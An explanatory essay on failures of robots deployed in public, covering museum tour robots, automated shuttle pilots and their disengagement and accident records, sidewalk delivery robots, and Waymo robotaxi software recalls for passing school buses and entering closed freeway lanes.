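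The RHINO and Minerva runs showed that a robot could find its way through a crowd, which was in doubt at the time, but they were too short for researchers to learn much about rarer faults. The Robox fleet had one navigation software fault roughly every 17 kilometres. At that rate, a run as long as RHINO's would produce about one such fault, and one as long as Minerva's would produce two or three. Tomatis and colleagues report that some errors turned up within days and others only after one or two months. The scanner fault appeared in week five, by which time RHINO or Minerva would have been back in its laboratory.

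### The Carnegie Mellon robots

A group at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, by contrast, left its robots in museums for years. The roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh describes the project in *Robots in Exhibitions*. Chips began giving tours of the dinosaur hall at the Carnegie Museum of Natural History in May 1998. Sweetlips followed a year later in the same museum's wildlife hall, and Joe Historybot started at a nearby history museum in July 1999. When the last of them went out of service in April 2002, the three had operated for a combined 2,500 days or more.

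Nobody accompanied these robots, so they had to recognise their own failures. At first Chips sent a message to an engineer's pager whenever something went wrong. The engineers then programmed the robot to check the result of every command and, if it was wrong, to reset the device and try again. For instance, if the battery voltage did not rise after the robot plugged itself into its charger, it backed out into the hallway and repeated the manoeuvre. Retrying usually worked because small differences in the surroundings gave the same program a different outcome. After two years the robots could detect nearly all of their own failures.

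Nourbakhsh reports a mean time between failures of 72 to 216 hours, 22 to 66 times that of Robox. Better engineering explains part of the gap, but his robots also had an easier job. They followed fixed routes past artificial landmarks, and the museum had put one of them, Sweetlips, in the wildlife hall because few people went there. Each Robox dealt with about 51 visitors an hour. The two figures are also measured differently, because Nourbakhsh's leaves out malfunctions that the robots recovered from without human help, such as a failed docking that succeeded on the second try. Retrying made the robots more useful, but it also kept many small malfunctions out of his figure.

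Visitors to the Pittsburgh museums pushed the robots off course to see whether they would recover, and pressed the red emergency stop to see what it did. People had also tried to lead RHINO astray in Bonn, and visitors in Neuchâtel pressed the emergency stop too. By late 2002, designers had published evidence from three countries that the public will interfere with a robot out of curiosity.

The end of the Pittsburgh project revealed a maintenance cost that testing would not have. The natural history museum would have had to spend more than $10,000 a year on labour and parts, mainly new batteries every three months. The director who had championed the robots had left, and the remaining staff had grown so used to them that nobody fought to keep them. The group's next design put more weight on upkeep. *The Design of a Highly Reliable Robot for Unmediated Museum Interaction* (Nourbakhsh, Hamner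 and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot meant to be easy for museum employees to return to service by themselves. The group placed it in five museums across the United States.

### TritonBot

TritonBot was a receptionist and tour guide in an office building at the University of California San Diego. It greeted people whose faces its camera detected, asked their names, offered them quiz questions and led them around the ground floor. Its developer built it to study how robots fail over long periods, and *Reliability Engineering for Long-term Deployment of Autonomous Service Robots* (Wang, 2020) gives an unusually frank account of the results. TritonBot had three main deployments.

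| Deployment | Operating hours | Greetings | Greetings per hour | Published MTBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, tours in the hallway | 108.7 | 2,950 | 27 | 56.1 hours |
| Summer 2019, stationary in a restricted room | 1,902 | 108 | 0.06 | 952 hours |
| Autumn 2019, tours in the hallway | 195.0 | 3,506 | 18 | 57.0 hours |

The summer figure is by far the best but the least informative, because the robot stood still in a room that few people could enter and met somebody about once every 18 hours. The summer did reveal one problem, when the robot's computer failed on 17 July and nobody reset it until 8 August.

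TritonBot's faults appeared quickly in the hallway. When it asked "May I ask what is your name?", some people answered "Yes", and it replied "Nice to meet you, Yes." It tried to start a conversation with a clock face. When visitors left in the middle of a tour, it kept lecturing to an empty corridor. When its charging port broke, it drove back and forth trying to dock until a student noticed. Wang fixed most of these faults between the deployments, for example by making the robot check for legs as well as a face before speaking. Wang also wrote RoboVac, a tool that injects faults into a robot's software, such as noise in the laser scans.

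Fourteen of the 46 entries in the operator's log for autumn 2019 record the same fault, in which the program that controlled the robot's behaviour stalled when it could not reach a logging service. The same fault had occurred three times in 2018, and Wang had fixed the logging service afterwards. It returned after an update to ROS, the widely used robotics software on which TritonBot ran, and Wang decided to leave it in place as an example of a repeated failure.

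Another ten entries record people interfering with the robot by turning its head to one side, moving its arm, lowering its volume or pressing its emergency stop. On 15 October the operator noticed that TritonBot had received no replies from visitors the day before. Somebody, most likely a stranger, had muted the microphone. The robot had kept greeting people without detecting any error. The retries that worked so well in Pittsburgh would not have helped, because no command had failed.

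The published mean time between failures (MTBF) of 57 hours does not fit this log, because it would mean only three or four failures in 195 operating hours, and the logging fault alone occurred 14 times. The calculation may have included nights and weekends when the robot was idle. Excluding entries that record only pauses, adjustments and follow-ups leaves about 40 failures, or an MTBF of roughly five hours. That is close to Robox's MTBF 17 years earlier, although the Robox figure counts only critical failures.

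### Calling a person for help

Some failures still need a person to fix them, and more recent robots are designed to make that help quick. Sobi, a guide robot at Leibniz University Hannover, patrolled a building there for 16 days, covering 66.6 kilometres and charging itself along the way (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021, *Sobi*). Its software restarts any of the robot's programs that fail. If the robot cannot work out its position or find a way forward, it messages a list of supervisors. One of them opens a web page and either steers the robot using its cameras or marks its position on the map, which usually takes less than a minute.

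A robot like this can run for weeks with nobody standing beside it. But each of those messages still marks a failure, and a log that records only the times somebody walked over to the robot will miss them.

### Which failures needed the public

For each failure we can ask what the cheapest test without the public would have been.

| Failure | Cheapest test that would probably have shown it |
|---|---|
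| Crashes of Robox's interaction software | Leave one robot running over a weekend |
| Robox's frozen laser scan | Unplug a scanner while the robot is moving |
| TritonBot's stalls | Run the robot for a few days after the software update |
| "Red for French"; "Nice to meet you, Yes" | Bring in a few dozen volunteers and give them no instructions |
| Robots lost after pushing | Drag a robot by hand (this shows the fault but not how common it will be) |
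| TritonBot's muted microphone | Mute it on purpose, if anybody thinks of it |
| Blocking as a game; visitors copying the staff | Probably none without a crowd |

Ordinary bugs, in the form of interaction crashes and navigation software faults, accounted for 3,406 of Robox's 4,086 critical failures, or 83 per cent. The team first found these bugs among visitors only because it had so little time for testing. Debugging the robots this way was tolerable at Expo.02 because the machines were slow and nobody is known to have been hurt. It still required about 26 interventions a day, and visitors in the first few weeks got a noticeably worse exhibition than those who came in July.

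Only a small share of the logged failures were of a new kind, and most of those began with people reacting to the robot or to one another. Staff under pressure to clear a jam skipped the switch, visitors copied the staff, and people kept blocking a robot because it complained. Volunteers who come in one at a time and follow instructions are unlikely to do any of this.

However, later robots also ran into kinds of failure that were already known. Strangers pressing the emergency stop may have surprised the designers of the first museum robots, but by 2019 the problem had been in print for 17 years, and TritonBot's log still records it several times. Later developers could have tested for it before opening day, along with pushing, blocking and muting.

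## What shuttles and delivery robots revealed on public streets

When a Robox stopped in its exhibition hall, it usually just delayed the tour. Automated shuttles and sidewalk delivery robots also respond to most problems by stopping. On a street, however, the stop may make passengers slide off their seats, and the stopped machine may block the only way through while traffic keeps moving around it. In several of the incidents below, the vehicle behaved as its designers had programmed it to.

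### How engineers prepare a shuttle for a route

An automated shuttle is a small electric bus, typically with no steering wheel or pedals. Engineers map the route by driving along it with the shuttle's own sensors or a scanner on an ordinary vehicle, recording features such as kerbs, stop lines, signs and buildings. They then program the exact path the shuttle will follow and mark zones, such as crosswalks, that must be clear before it drives on. In service, the shuttle finds its position much as a Robox did, but also uses satellite signals. Where a route has few walls or poles for its laser scanners (*lidar*) to detect, the team may put up panels beside the road.

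The shuttles in the American pilots could not steer around obstacles on their own. If a parked car stuck out into the path, the shuttle stopped, and an attendant steered it around the car with a hand-held controller before switching back to automated driving. At stop signs, the attendant had to check that the road was clear and press a button before the shuttle continued. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had to approve each route and limited the shuttles to 12 miles per hour.

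### North Carolina's pilots

North Carolina's transport department ran four public pilots between 2020 and 2023 under a programme called CASSI, each with a single shuttle. The first, at N.C. State University, lasted 19 days and provided full service on only three of them. *CASSI Program Development* (Searcy and Good, 2025) gives figures for the other three pilots.

| Pilot | Route | Trips | Hours operated | Time driven automatically | Disengagements | Hours per disengagement |
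|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Brothers National Memorial, 2021 | 1.5 miles | 809 | 279 | 87.0% | 620 | 0.45 |
| Bond Park, Cary, 2023 | 1.6 miles | 494 | 331 | 98.3% | 179 | 1.9 |
| University of North Carolina at Charlotte, 2023 | 2.2 miles | 825 | 625 | 91.0% | 267 | 2.3 |

If every trip covered the whole route, the shuttles drove about 1,200, 800 and 1,800 miles.

Disengagements per hour fell by about three-quarters between the memorial and Bond Park. But the state had changed the manufacturer (from EasyMile to Navya), the operator, the mapping method and the site, so it is impossible to tell from these figures which change helped.

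The number of disengagements also doesn't show how long they lasted. At Bond Park the shuttle spent 1.7% of its time in manual mode, which works out at about two minutes per disengagement, compared with nearly 13 minutes at Charlotte. Charlotte had the fewest disengagements per hour, but its attendants did more of the driving than those at Bond Park.

Pilot programs count different events as disengagements. One that moved an EasyMile shuttle between sites in Utah in 2019 and 2020 logged 2,792 disengagements in 686 hours, or one every 15 minutes, although the shuttle drove itself for over 99% of the distance. This pilot counted every interruption of automated driving. In 1,219 cases the attendant let the shuttle coast to a halt, 370 were automatic emergency stops, and the other 1,203 were switches to manual control, or one every 34 minutes.

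A pilot also reveals only the failures that its riders bring out. The memorial's shuttle carried 3,380 passengers, and attendants put out the wheelchair ramp 193 times. Charlotte's carried 565, fewer than one per trip, and nobody needed the ramp in 23 weeks, so its record doesn't show how well the shuttle served wheelchair users.

### Disengagements by segment at Charlotte

The Charlotte route was the most complex of the four. Golchin, Grandhi and colleagues (2024), in *UNC Charlotte Autonomous Shuttle Pilot Study*, sorted its disengagements by cause. Intersections with traffic lights accounted for 119 of the 267. Other road users accounted for 49, vegetation for 24, lost positioning or data signals for 21, blocked stops for 18 and detected obstacles for 13. (Their text gives a total of 244, which is the sum of these six causes without the smaller ones.)

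The shuttle received the state of each traffic light by radio. When the connection failed, the attendant drove through by hand so that the shuttle would not stop at a green light. A similar link had worked when engineers in Utah tested it in a car park with an EasyMile shuttle and a portable traffic signal. On the Charlotte campus, with a different make of shuttle, the link became the largest source of disengagements.

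Some repairs worked better than others. In August the shuttle disengaged 22 times on one residential segment, mainly because its sensors registered overgrown branches as obstacles. The university trimmed the branches, and branch-related disengagements fell sharply in the following months. The traffic-light problem persisted, and the worst segment, beside the student union, had its highest count in December. Overall, the shuttle still became more dependable, running for 76% of its scheduled hours in August and 96% in December.

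Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha (2025), in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed*, estimated how much a disengagement slowed the shuttle on each part of the route. Leaving out the terms for weather, crosswalks, intermediate stops and so on, their model is:

log(expected speed) = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ) × D

Here D is 1 if the shuttle disengaged on segment i and 0 otherwise. The terms a and b are averages for the whole route, and uᵢ and vᵢ are segment i's differences from those averages. The estimate of b is −0.803. Since e to the power −0.803 is about 0.45, speed was about 55% lower on average when the shuttle disengaged. The effect ranged from about −2.5 (92% slower) to +0.5 (65% faster) across segments.

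The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular stretch of road. The estimates for individual segments are also unreliable, because the route had only seven. The model gives a correlation of exactly −1 between uᵢ and vᵢ, which usually means that there are too few data to estimate both. The model also doesn't show that disengagements caused all of the delay, since a crowded crossing can both slow a shuttle and make the attendant take over. It does support repairing the worst segments before trying to improve the whole route.

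### Removing the attendant at Kongsberg

In 2021 the Norwegian town of Kongsberg ran an EasyMile shuttle with nobody in charge on board. It ran in a technology park with controlled entry, and the speed limit was 11 kilometres per hour. Sohjoa Last Mile's *The Kongsberg Pilot* describes four phases. In the first, an operator rode along. In the second, a trainee supervisor also watched from a control room. In the third, the supervisor took charge while an operator in plain clothes sat among the passengers. In the last, the operator waited in the control room, close enough to reach the shuttle on foot within five minutes.

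| | Phases 1 to 3 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,628 km | 358 km |
| Passengers | 46 | 112 |
| Time driven automatically | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Automatic emergency stops | 241 | 59 |
| Operator interventions | 473 | 25 |

Sohjoa Last Mile reports that emergency stops and interventions both decreased significantly. The number of emergency stops fell only because the shuttle drove much less in phase 4. They happened slightly more often per kilometre, with one every 6.8 kilometres before that phase and one every 6.1 during it. Interventions did become rarer, going from one every 3.4 kilometres to one every 14. Parked cars had been the main reason for switching to manual control, and the team had persuaded people not to park on the shuttle's path and moved the path by a few centimetres in places. But some of the decrease probably came from having nobody on board to step in.

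The pilot also shows how criteria for moving to the next phase can loosen in practice. EasyMile required fewer than 0.1 emergency stops per hour before the next phase. The shuttle made 241 stops in fewer than 500 hours during phases 1 to 3, or about one every two hours, which is five times the limit. Yet the team recorded only two exceptions to the criteria, neither of them for this. EasyMile was willing to disregard stops caused by programming bugs, which may explain the difference.

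When no attendant was on board, the supervisor depended on the shuttle's cameras, which worked poorly in bright sunlight. The pictures also froze occasionally, and nobody found out why. Whenever this happened, an operator went back on board.

### How other road users reacted

Disengagement logs record what the shuttle and its attendant did but not how everyone else behaved. Researchers at TØI, a Norwegian transport research institute, therefore filmed shuttles in ordinary traffic and analysed several hundred hours of video from four pilots. In *How automated shuttles handle regular urban traffic?*, Pokorny, Skender and Bjørnskau (2021) report that there were no accidents in the recordings and that the shuttles handled most situations well.

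The shuttles drove slowly and kept strictly to the rules, and some drivers lost patience. At one place in Oslo, 14% of drivers who had a chance to overtake did so illegally, across a double yellow line. In a residential part of the town of Ski, half of the drivers failed to give way to the shuttle at junctions where it had priority. Without the same counts for an ordinary slow bus, we can't tell how much of this was a reaction to automation.

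The shuttles also braked hard for harmless things, including a bird, and then often had trouble starting again. Sometimes a shuttle and another road user both stopped, each waiting for the other, until the attendant took over. In Ski, the attendants began taking over as soon as they saw a pedestrian ahead. This spared passengers some unnecessary stops but left no record of how the software would have responded to those pedestrians.

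More seriously, shuttles sometimes failed to give way to a pedestrian coming from the left on a marked crossing. Pokorny and colleagues compare one of their clips to a 2021 accident at the Tokyo Paralympics, when a Toyota shuttle drove through a crossing and hit a visually impaired athlete.

### Las Vegas, 2017: a truck reverses into a stopped shuttle

On 8 November 2017 a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas carried passengers for the first time, after three weeks of testing by its operator, Keolis. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, describes how the shuttle collided that day with a delivery truck reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected the truck at 45 metres, began to slow at 30 metres and had almost stopped at 3.1 metres, when the attendant pressed the emergency stop. Navya had programmed the shuttle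 to stop three metres from any obstacle.

The truck kept moving toward the shuttle. The attendant and passengers waved at the driver, but 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it. Nobody was hurt. The driver had assumed the shuttle would stop a "reasonable" distance away and was watching the parked cars on his other side.

The shuttle's rule worked for stationary obstacles, but nobody had planned for one that moved towards a shuttle that had already stopped. A human driver would have honked or backed up. The attendant could have done both with the hand-held controller, but it was in a closed storage space. The investigators concluded that the truck driver was probably at fault and that the attendant's lack of quick access to the controller contributed, according to KNPR's *Feds* (2019). Keolis then told its attendants to keep the controller available throughout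 each trip.

### Columbus, 2020: a passenger falls

On 20 February 2020, an EasyMile shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, pulled away from a stop, reached 7.1 miles per hour and braked suddenly. A passenger slid from her seat to the floor. Five days later, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). The city's transport programme, Smart Columbus (2020), traced the sudden braking to a slight deviation in the shuttle's steering.

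The shuttle was meant to brake hard when it detected such a deviation. Hard braking protects people outside the vehicle but endangers those inside, who in this case had no warning and were not wearing seat belts. The danger was not hard to see, since the Utah shuttle made about three emergency stops a day.

EasyMile adjusted its safety rules to reduce sudden stops, and operators in Columbus received extra training. NHTSA allowed service to resume only if passengers sat and wore seat belts. Smart Columbus still warned riders that the shuttle might stop without notice. The seat belts were the more dependable fix because they also protect riders from stops whose causes nobody has found yet.

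### Whitby, 2021: a crash in manual mode

The worst injury occurred when the automation was off. On 16 December 2021, an Olli shuttle made by the American company Local Motors was travelling through Whitby, Ontario, with only its 23-year-old attendant aboard. It went out of control, veered across the opposite lane and hit a tree, leaving the attendant with life-threatening injuries, according to the police statement in *Durham Police* (Today's Northumberland, 2022). The local transit agency later said it expected the attendant to recover fully.

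Police found that the attendant had been driving in manual mode, which disabled the systems designed to mitigate hazards (Global News). The shuttle thus worked as its makers intended, but its design gave the occupant less protection in manual mode than in automated mode. Pilot projects treat manual control as the fallback when automation fails, but in this case someone was badly hurt under manual control. The police statement does not explain why the shuttle lost control. The pilot project had covered 2,390 kilometres and carried 250 passengers in four months (insauga's *Whitby's autonomous shuttle, Ollie, WAVEs goodbye as the project ends*), and it never resumed.

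### Do lessons pass from one pilot to the next?

Some lessons from one shuttle site have been passed on to others. EasyMile sent new software to all its sites about every six months. After a passenger's fall in Columbus, it drew up a safety plan with input from the city and ten other American operators, and all of them had to follow it before carrying passengers again (Smart Columbus' *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)*). *Lessons learned from setting up a demonstration site with autonomous shuttle operation* (Anund, Ludovic and colleagues, 2022) describes experience in Brussels, Linköping and Turin so that later sites can avoid the same mistakes.

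The accidents give less reason for confidence. Before the Columbus fall, a passenger on the Utah shuttle slid off the seat and was slightly injured when the shuttle made an emergency stop at 11 miles per hour. The Utah team lowered the top speed to 10 miles per hour, put up warning stickers and stuck rough tape to the seats, but did not fit seat belts. The same failure then happened in Columbus, on a shuttle from the same manufacturer. Every American site changed its rules only after this second fall and an order from the regulator.

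In February 2020, 27 months after the Las Vegas collision, a similar one happened at N.C. State when a human driver reversed into the EasyMile shuttle. Keolis's new policy did not apply because it covered only Keolis's attendants, and the EasyMile shuttle had a different operator.

Even within one programme, a known problem could recur at new sites. Tall grass slowed the shuttle at the Wright Brothers memorial in 2021, so the park mowed more often. Overgrown plants caused trouble again at Bond Park in the spring of 2023 and at Charlotte that summer. Searcy and Good list trimming among the normal preparations for a route, so the department knew about the problem, but plants grow back and each new site has its own gardeners.

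Some knowledge is lost when the company that holds it closes. Local Motors closed in January 2022 for reasons unrelated to the Whitby crash a month earlier. Toronto had tested the same model on its roads the previous autumn but ended its trial before carrying members of the public, partly because nobody was left to support the vehicle (City of Toronto).

There is also disagreement about whether to change the roads or the shuttles. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Future automated shuttle deployments should incorporate route design features* (2025) recommends dedicated lanes and simpler surroundings. Anund and colleagues argue that manufacturers should instead make shuttles that can handle existing roads. The department's advice would give passengers better service sooner, but a shuttle in its own lane meets fewer parked cars and impatient drivers, so its engineers learn less about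 how it handles them.

These findings come from only about 23,000 kilometres of driving, in vehicles from three manufacturers. That total covers the three North Carolina pilots in the table, Utah, Kongsberg, Whitby and the three cities that Anund and colleagues describe. It was enough driving to reveal common problems such as hard stops and parked cars, but too little to expect rare ones to appear.

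### Delivery robots on the sidewalk

Sidewalk delivery robots are lighter and slower than shuttles, but they share a narrow space with pedestrians who never agreed to meet them. An early warning came from Pittsburgh in 2019, when a student who used a wheelchair was crossing a road and a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed. By her account, she had to force her way past it to get out of the traffic. It is sensible for a robot to wait at the edge of the road for a gap in the traffic, unless it blocks a ramp that someone needs.

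Similar conflicts still occurred years later. In September 2025 a man on a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, California, posted a video of a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly getting in his way. Someone on foot could have stepped around it, but a scooter needs a wide, smooth path. In January 2026 a robot from another company, Coco, stopped on a railway crossing in Miami, and a passenger train destroyed it. Coco blamed a hardware fault. A robot that breaks down on a railway crossing may not have time to wait for help, as it could on most sidewalks.

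These single incidents cannot establish a failure rate. Federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated motor vehicles, while reports about sidewalk robots may go to the operator, a city hotline or social media. In Chicago, a resident who petitioned for a pause in the city's pilot began collecting incident reports from the public. Such reports can reveal failure modes that an operator has missed, especially ones that affect people who are not its customers, but they cannot show how common those failures are because people who had no trouble seldom write in.

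## How robotaxi failures are found and repaired, and whether the repairs hold

Robotaxi failures are better documented than those of delivery robots because American law requires robotaxi operators to report safety defects to the regulator, NHTSA. A company that decides its cars have a defect files a Part 573 report, named after the rule that requires it, describing the defect, the events that led to its discovery and the remedy. A *software recall* is a report of this kind in which the remedy is a software update, so the cars usually stay on the road. Waymo's reports from 2025 and 2026 give exact dates, so readers can trace a failure from the first event to the repair and, in two cases, to its return.

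### From an event to a repair

A company first has to notice that something went wrong, which is easy after a collision. But when a car drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, its log records an ordinary, planned manoeuvre, and somebody has to check whether it was legal. Waymo monitors its fleet for such events. Police officers, riders, television stations and school bus cameras catch others.

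Analysts then group the event with similar ones and check whether the group is growing. A single odd manoeuvre may have dozens of explanations, but a cluster that begins soon after a software release suggests that the release is the cause. Engineers look for the cause by replaying the recorded sensor data through the software and changing one thing at a time until the behaviour disappears. In the meantime, the company can impose limits, such as keeping its cars off certain roads. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides on limits and urgent repairs, and a Safety Board decides whether to file a recall.

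The company then changes the software and must check that the failure no longer occurs in the recorded events and that nothing else has broken. It installs the new version in stages and keeps counting failures afterwards. It also needs to count the situations its cars handled correctly, since five failures in a thousand encounters call for a different response than five in a million.

A company can complete all of these steps without removing the cause of a failure. Suppose a robotaxi drives into a lane that a road crew has closed with cones, and the company finds the failure in the car's log. Marking the closure on its map will keep its cars out of that lane, but to remove the cause, the company has to make the cars recognise closed lanes that aren't on the map. Outsiders can't tell which repair the company made until a crew closes another lane that isn't on the map.

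### A courtesy rule and a school bus

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars also followed an older courtesy rule to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new way of predicting other road users' intentions.

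According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car would stop for a school bus as it should, but the new prediction method would then lead the software to calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The courtesy rule would then make the car drive on while the stop arm was still out. The courtesy rule had not caused this before, and the new prediction method may well have been better in general. The regression came from the combination, so engineers who tested either part separately would have been unlikely to see it.

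The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove past the extended stop arm. Waymo's monitoring detected the event, but the company only later identified it as the first of its kind. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the Field Safety Committee decided to send out the repair as a *hotfix*, an update outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in steps between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event. The Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall filing of 10 December covers 3,067 cars, all already updated. Waymo attributes 12 citations, dated between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions to the fault.

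People outside Waymo were also looking for failures. In September, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, had the best evidence because it had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year.

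The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had a better repair. Waymo declined and set no interim limit, although 18 days passed between the decision to repair the cars and the last installation. The district's request was a lot for a taxi service to accept, since it covered about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. A narrower limit, such as keeping away from known bus stops at pick-up times, would have taken away less service.

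Waymo told the district on 5 November that the update was in place, but installation had only begun that day. The district recorded five more violations in the following two weeks and concluded that the repair had failed. Some or all of the cars involved may not yet have received the update.

### School buses after the repair

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in early December that the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). That month the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a further test. Waymo brought two cars, and the test ran for four hours. Austin's buses recorded another two or three violations after the test.

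The test was far too small to settle the matter. Waymo said in January that its cars met "thousands" of school buses every week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If that means 2,000, the cars met about 10,000 buses in the five or so school weeks between late November and mid-January. Reported failures rose by about five in Austin and up to three in Atlanta over that time, or roughly one per 1,250 encounters. If the two cars made 100 approaches in the car park, they had about an 8% chance of failing even once at that rate. The staged buses also lacked the surrounding traffic that may have set off the failures on the street.

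Peña's comparison with human drivers can be checked roughly. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 1,000 in five school weeks. Waymo's five passes are 0.5% of that, so its cars did as well as human drivers only if they made up at least 0.5% of the traffic around the buses. Americans drive a little under 200 miles a week per head, or almost 200 million miles in a city of a million people. If a quarter of Waymo's two million weekly miles were in Austin, its share of the traffic was about 0.25%, and its cars illegally passed buses about twice as often per mile as human drivers did. The factor of two is uncertain, because five passes is a small sample and Waymo's cars may spend more of their time than other cars on streets with buses. But the figures don't support the claim that Waymo's cars did better than human drivers.

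One of the violations shows a second kind of failure, in which a remote assistant gives the car a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a street in Austin and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by, and a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and a car behind it followed.

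The hotfix could not have prevented this, because the courtesy rule does not seem to have been involved. The software stopped the car and asked for help, but the assistant gave the wrong answer. The mistaken "no" sent the car past a bus that was loading children, whereas a mistaken "yes" would only have delayed it briefly. Because a mistaken "no" is so much more dangerous, it would make sense to require a second assistant to agree before a car that has stopped for a possible school bus may go on.

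There were probably other causes too. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that the Atlanta schools counted six violations beginning in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Video of those six shows a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. An Austin official said that some cars did not stop at all. Waymo's account of October refers to an increase in the rate at which its cars passed buses, which implies that some did so before. So the hotfix dealt with a regression that had made an existing problem worse. The older problem may have received less attention because it was rarer.

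On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation into whether a recall has worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the reported incidents happened after the repair was complete. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

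Both statements can be true, and neither shows whether the repair worked. The period after the repair was a year, compared with two months before it, and the fleet was larger, so most incidents could fall after the repair even if each car had become safer. Most incidents in the public counts from Austin and Atlanta happened before the repair, so NHTSA's total must include many that those counts lack. Eight months without a citation, even with a summer holiday in the middle, is real evidence of improvement in a city where every bus has cameras. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, because a citation requires a camera or a witness, and then a police officer who acts on it. If the later improvements removed the cause, they did so only by about March, some three months after the recall that was supposed to remove it.

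### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo introduced freeway driving gradually. At first its cars drove on freeways only with a safety driver, and from 2024 its employees could ride on Phoenix freeways without one, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. In November 2025 it opened freeway trips to customers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September.

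About five months after the public launch, one car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its cars' awareness of closures, then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives this chronology. In it, Waymo says the software prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over avoiding the construction zone, did not recognise the zone, or both.

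The April measures covered closures that Waymo could know about in advance. They did little for a car that had to work out from a row of cones that the next lane was closed. Waymo had fixed the form of the failure it found in April, but a month later more cars failed in another form.

Human drivers enter closed lanes one at a time, and a driver who sees another in trouble may avoid the same mistake. Seven cars running the same software, however, are likely to misread the same cones in the same way, so one night of roadworks can produce seven incursions. The number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of how often the software mishandles closures. A simple precaution would be to keep the whole fleet off a stretch of freeway as soon as one car enters a closed lane there.

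The Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June, but gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that has entered a zone. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June.

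Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports only that freeway driving resumed "in the summer", but the amended filing gives the date as 25 June. That was nine days after the first installation of the new software and four days before the last. Waymo may have sent only updated cars onto freeways in those four days. Either way, the cars had little time to encounter real closures with the new software before they carried customers on freeways, which was the repair's first large test.

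The repair did not hold. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo changed its software again to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three more cars entered closed freeway lanes on 9 November (Rivers, 2026). None of these events caused a collision or an injury.

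California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing three cars that had entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The date of the Burlingame event is uncertain. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman gave it as 5 November in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, but the recall notice describes three cars entering lanes closed by cones on 9 November. Engadget reported that the three Burlingame cars entered on separate occasions. There may have been two incidents with three cars each, or one incident reported with two different dates. If the Burlingame event was on 9 November, the cars failed there even after Waymo's second attempt at a repair.

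The rate of incursions per freeway mile may have fallen a good deal between spring and autumn, although the counts were similar, with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger in the autumn and Austin's freeways had been added, while restrictions had kept cars off freeways for part of the spring. Nobody outside the company can calculate the rate without the freeway mileage. Even if it did fall, the company had promised more than a partial improvement in the June recall.

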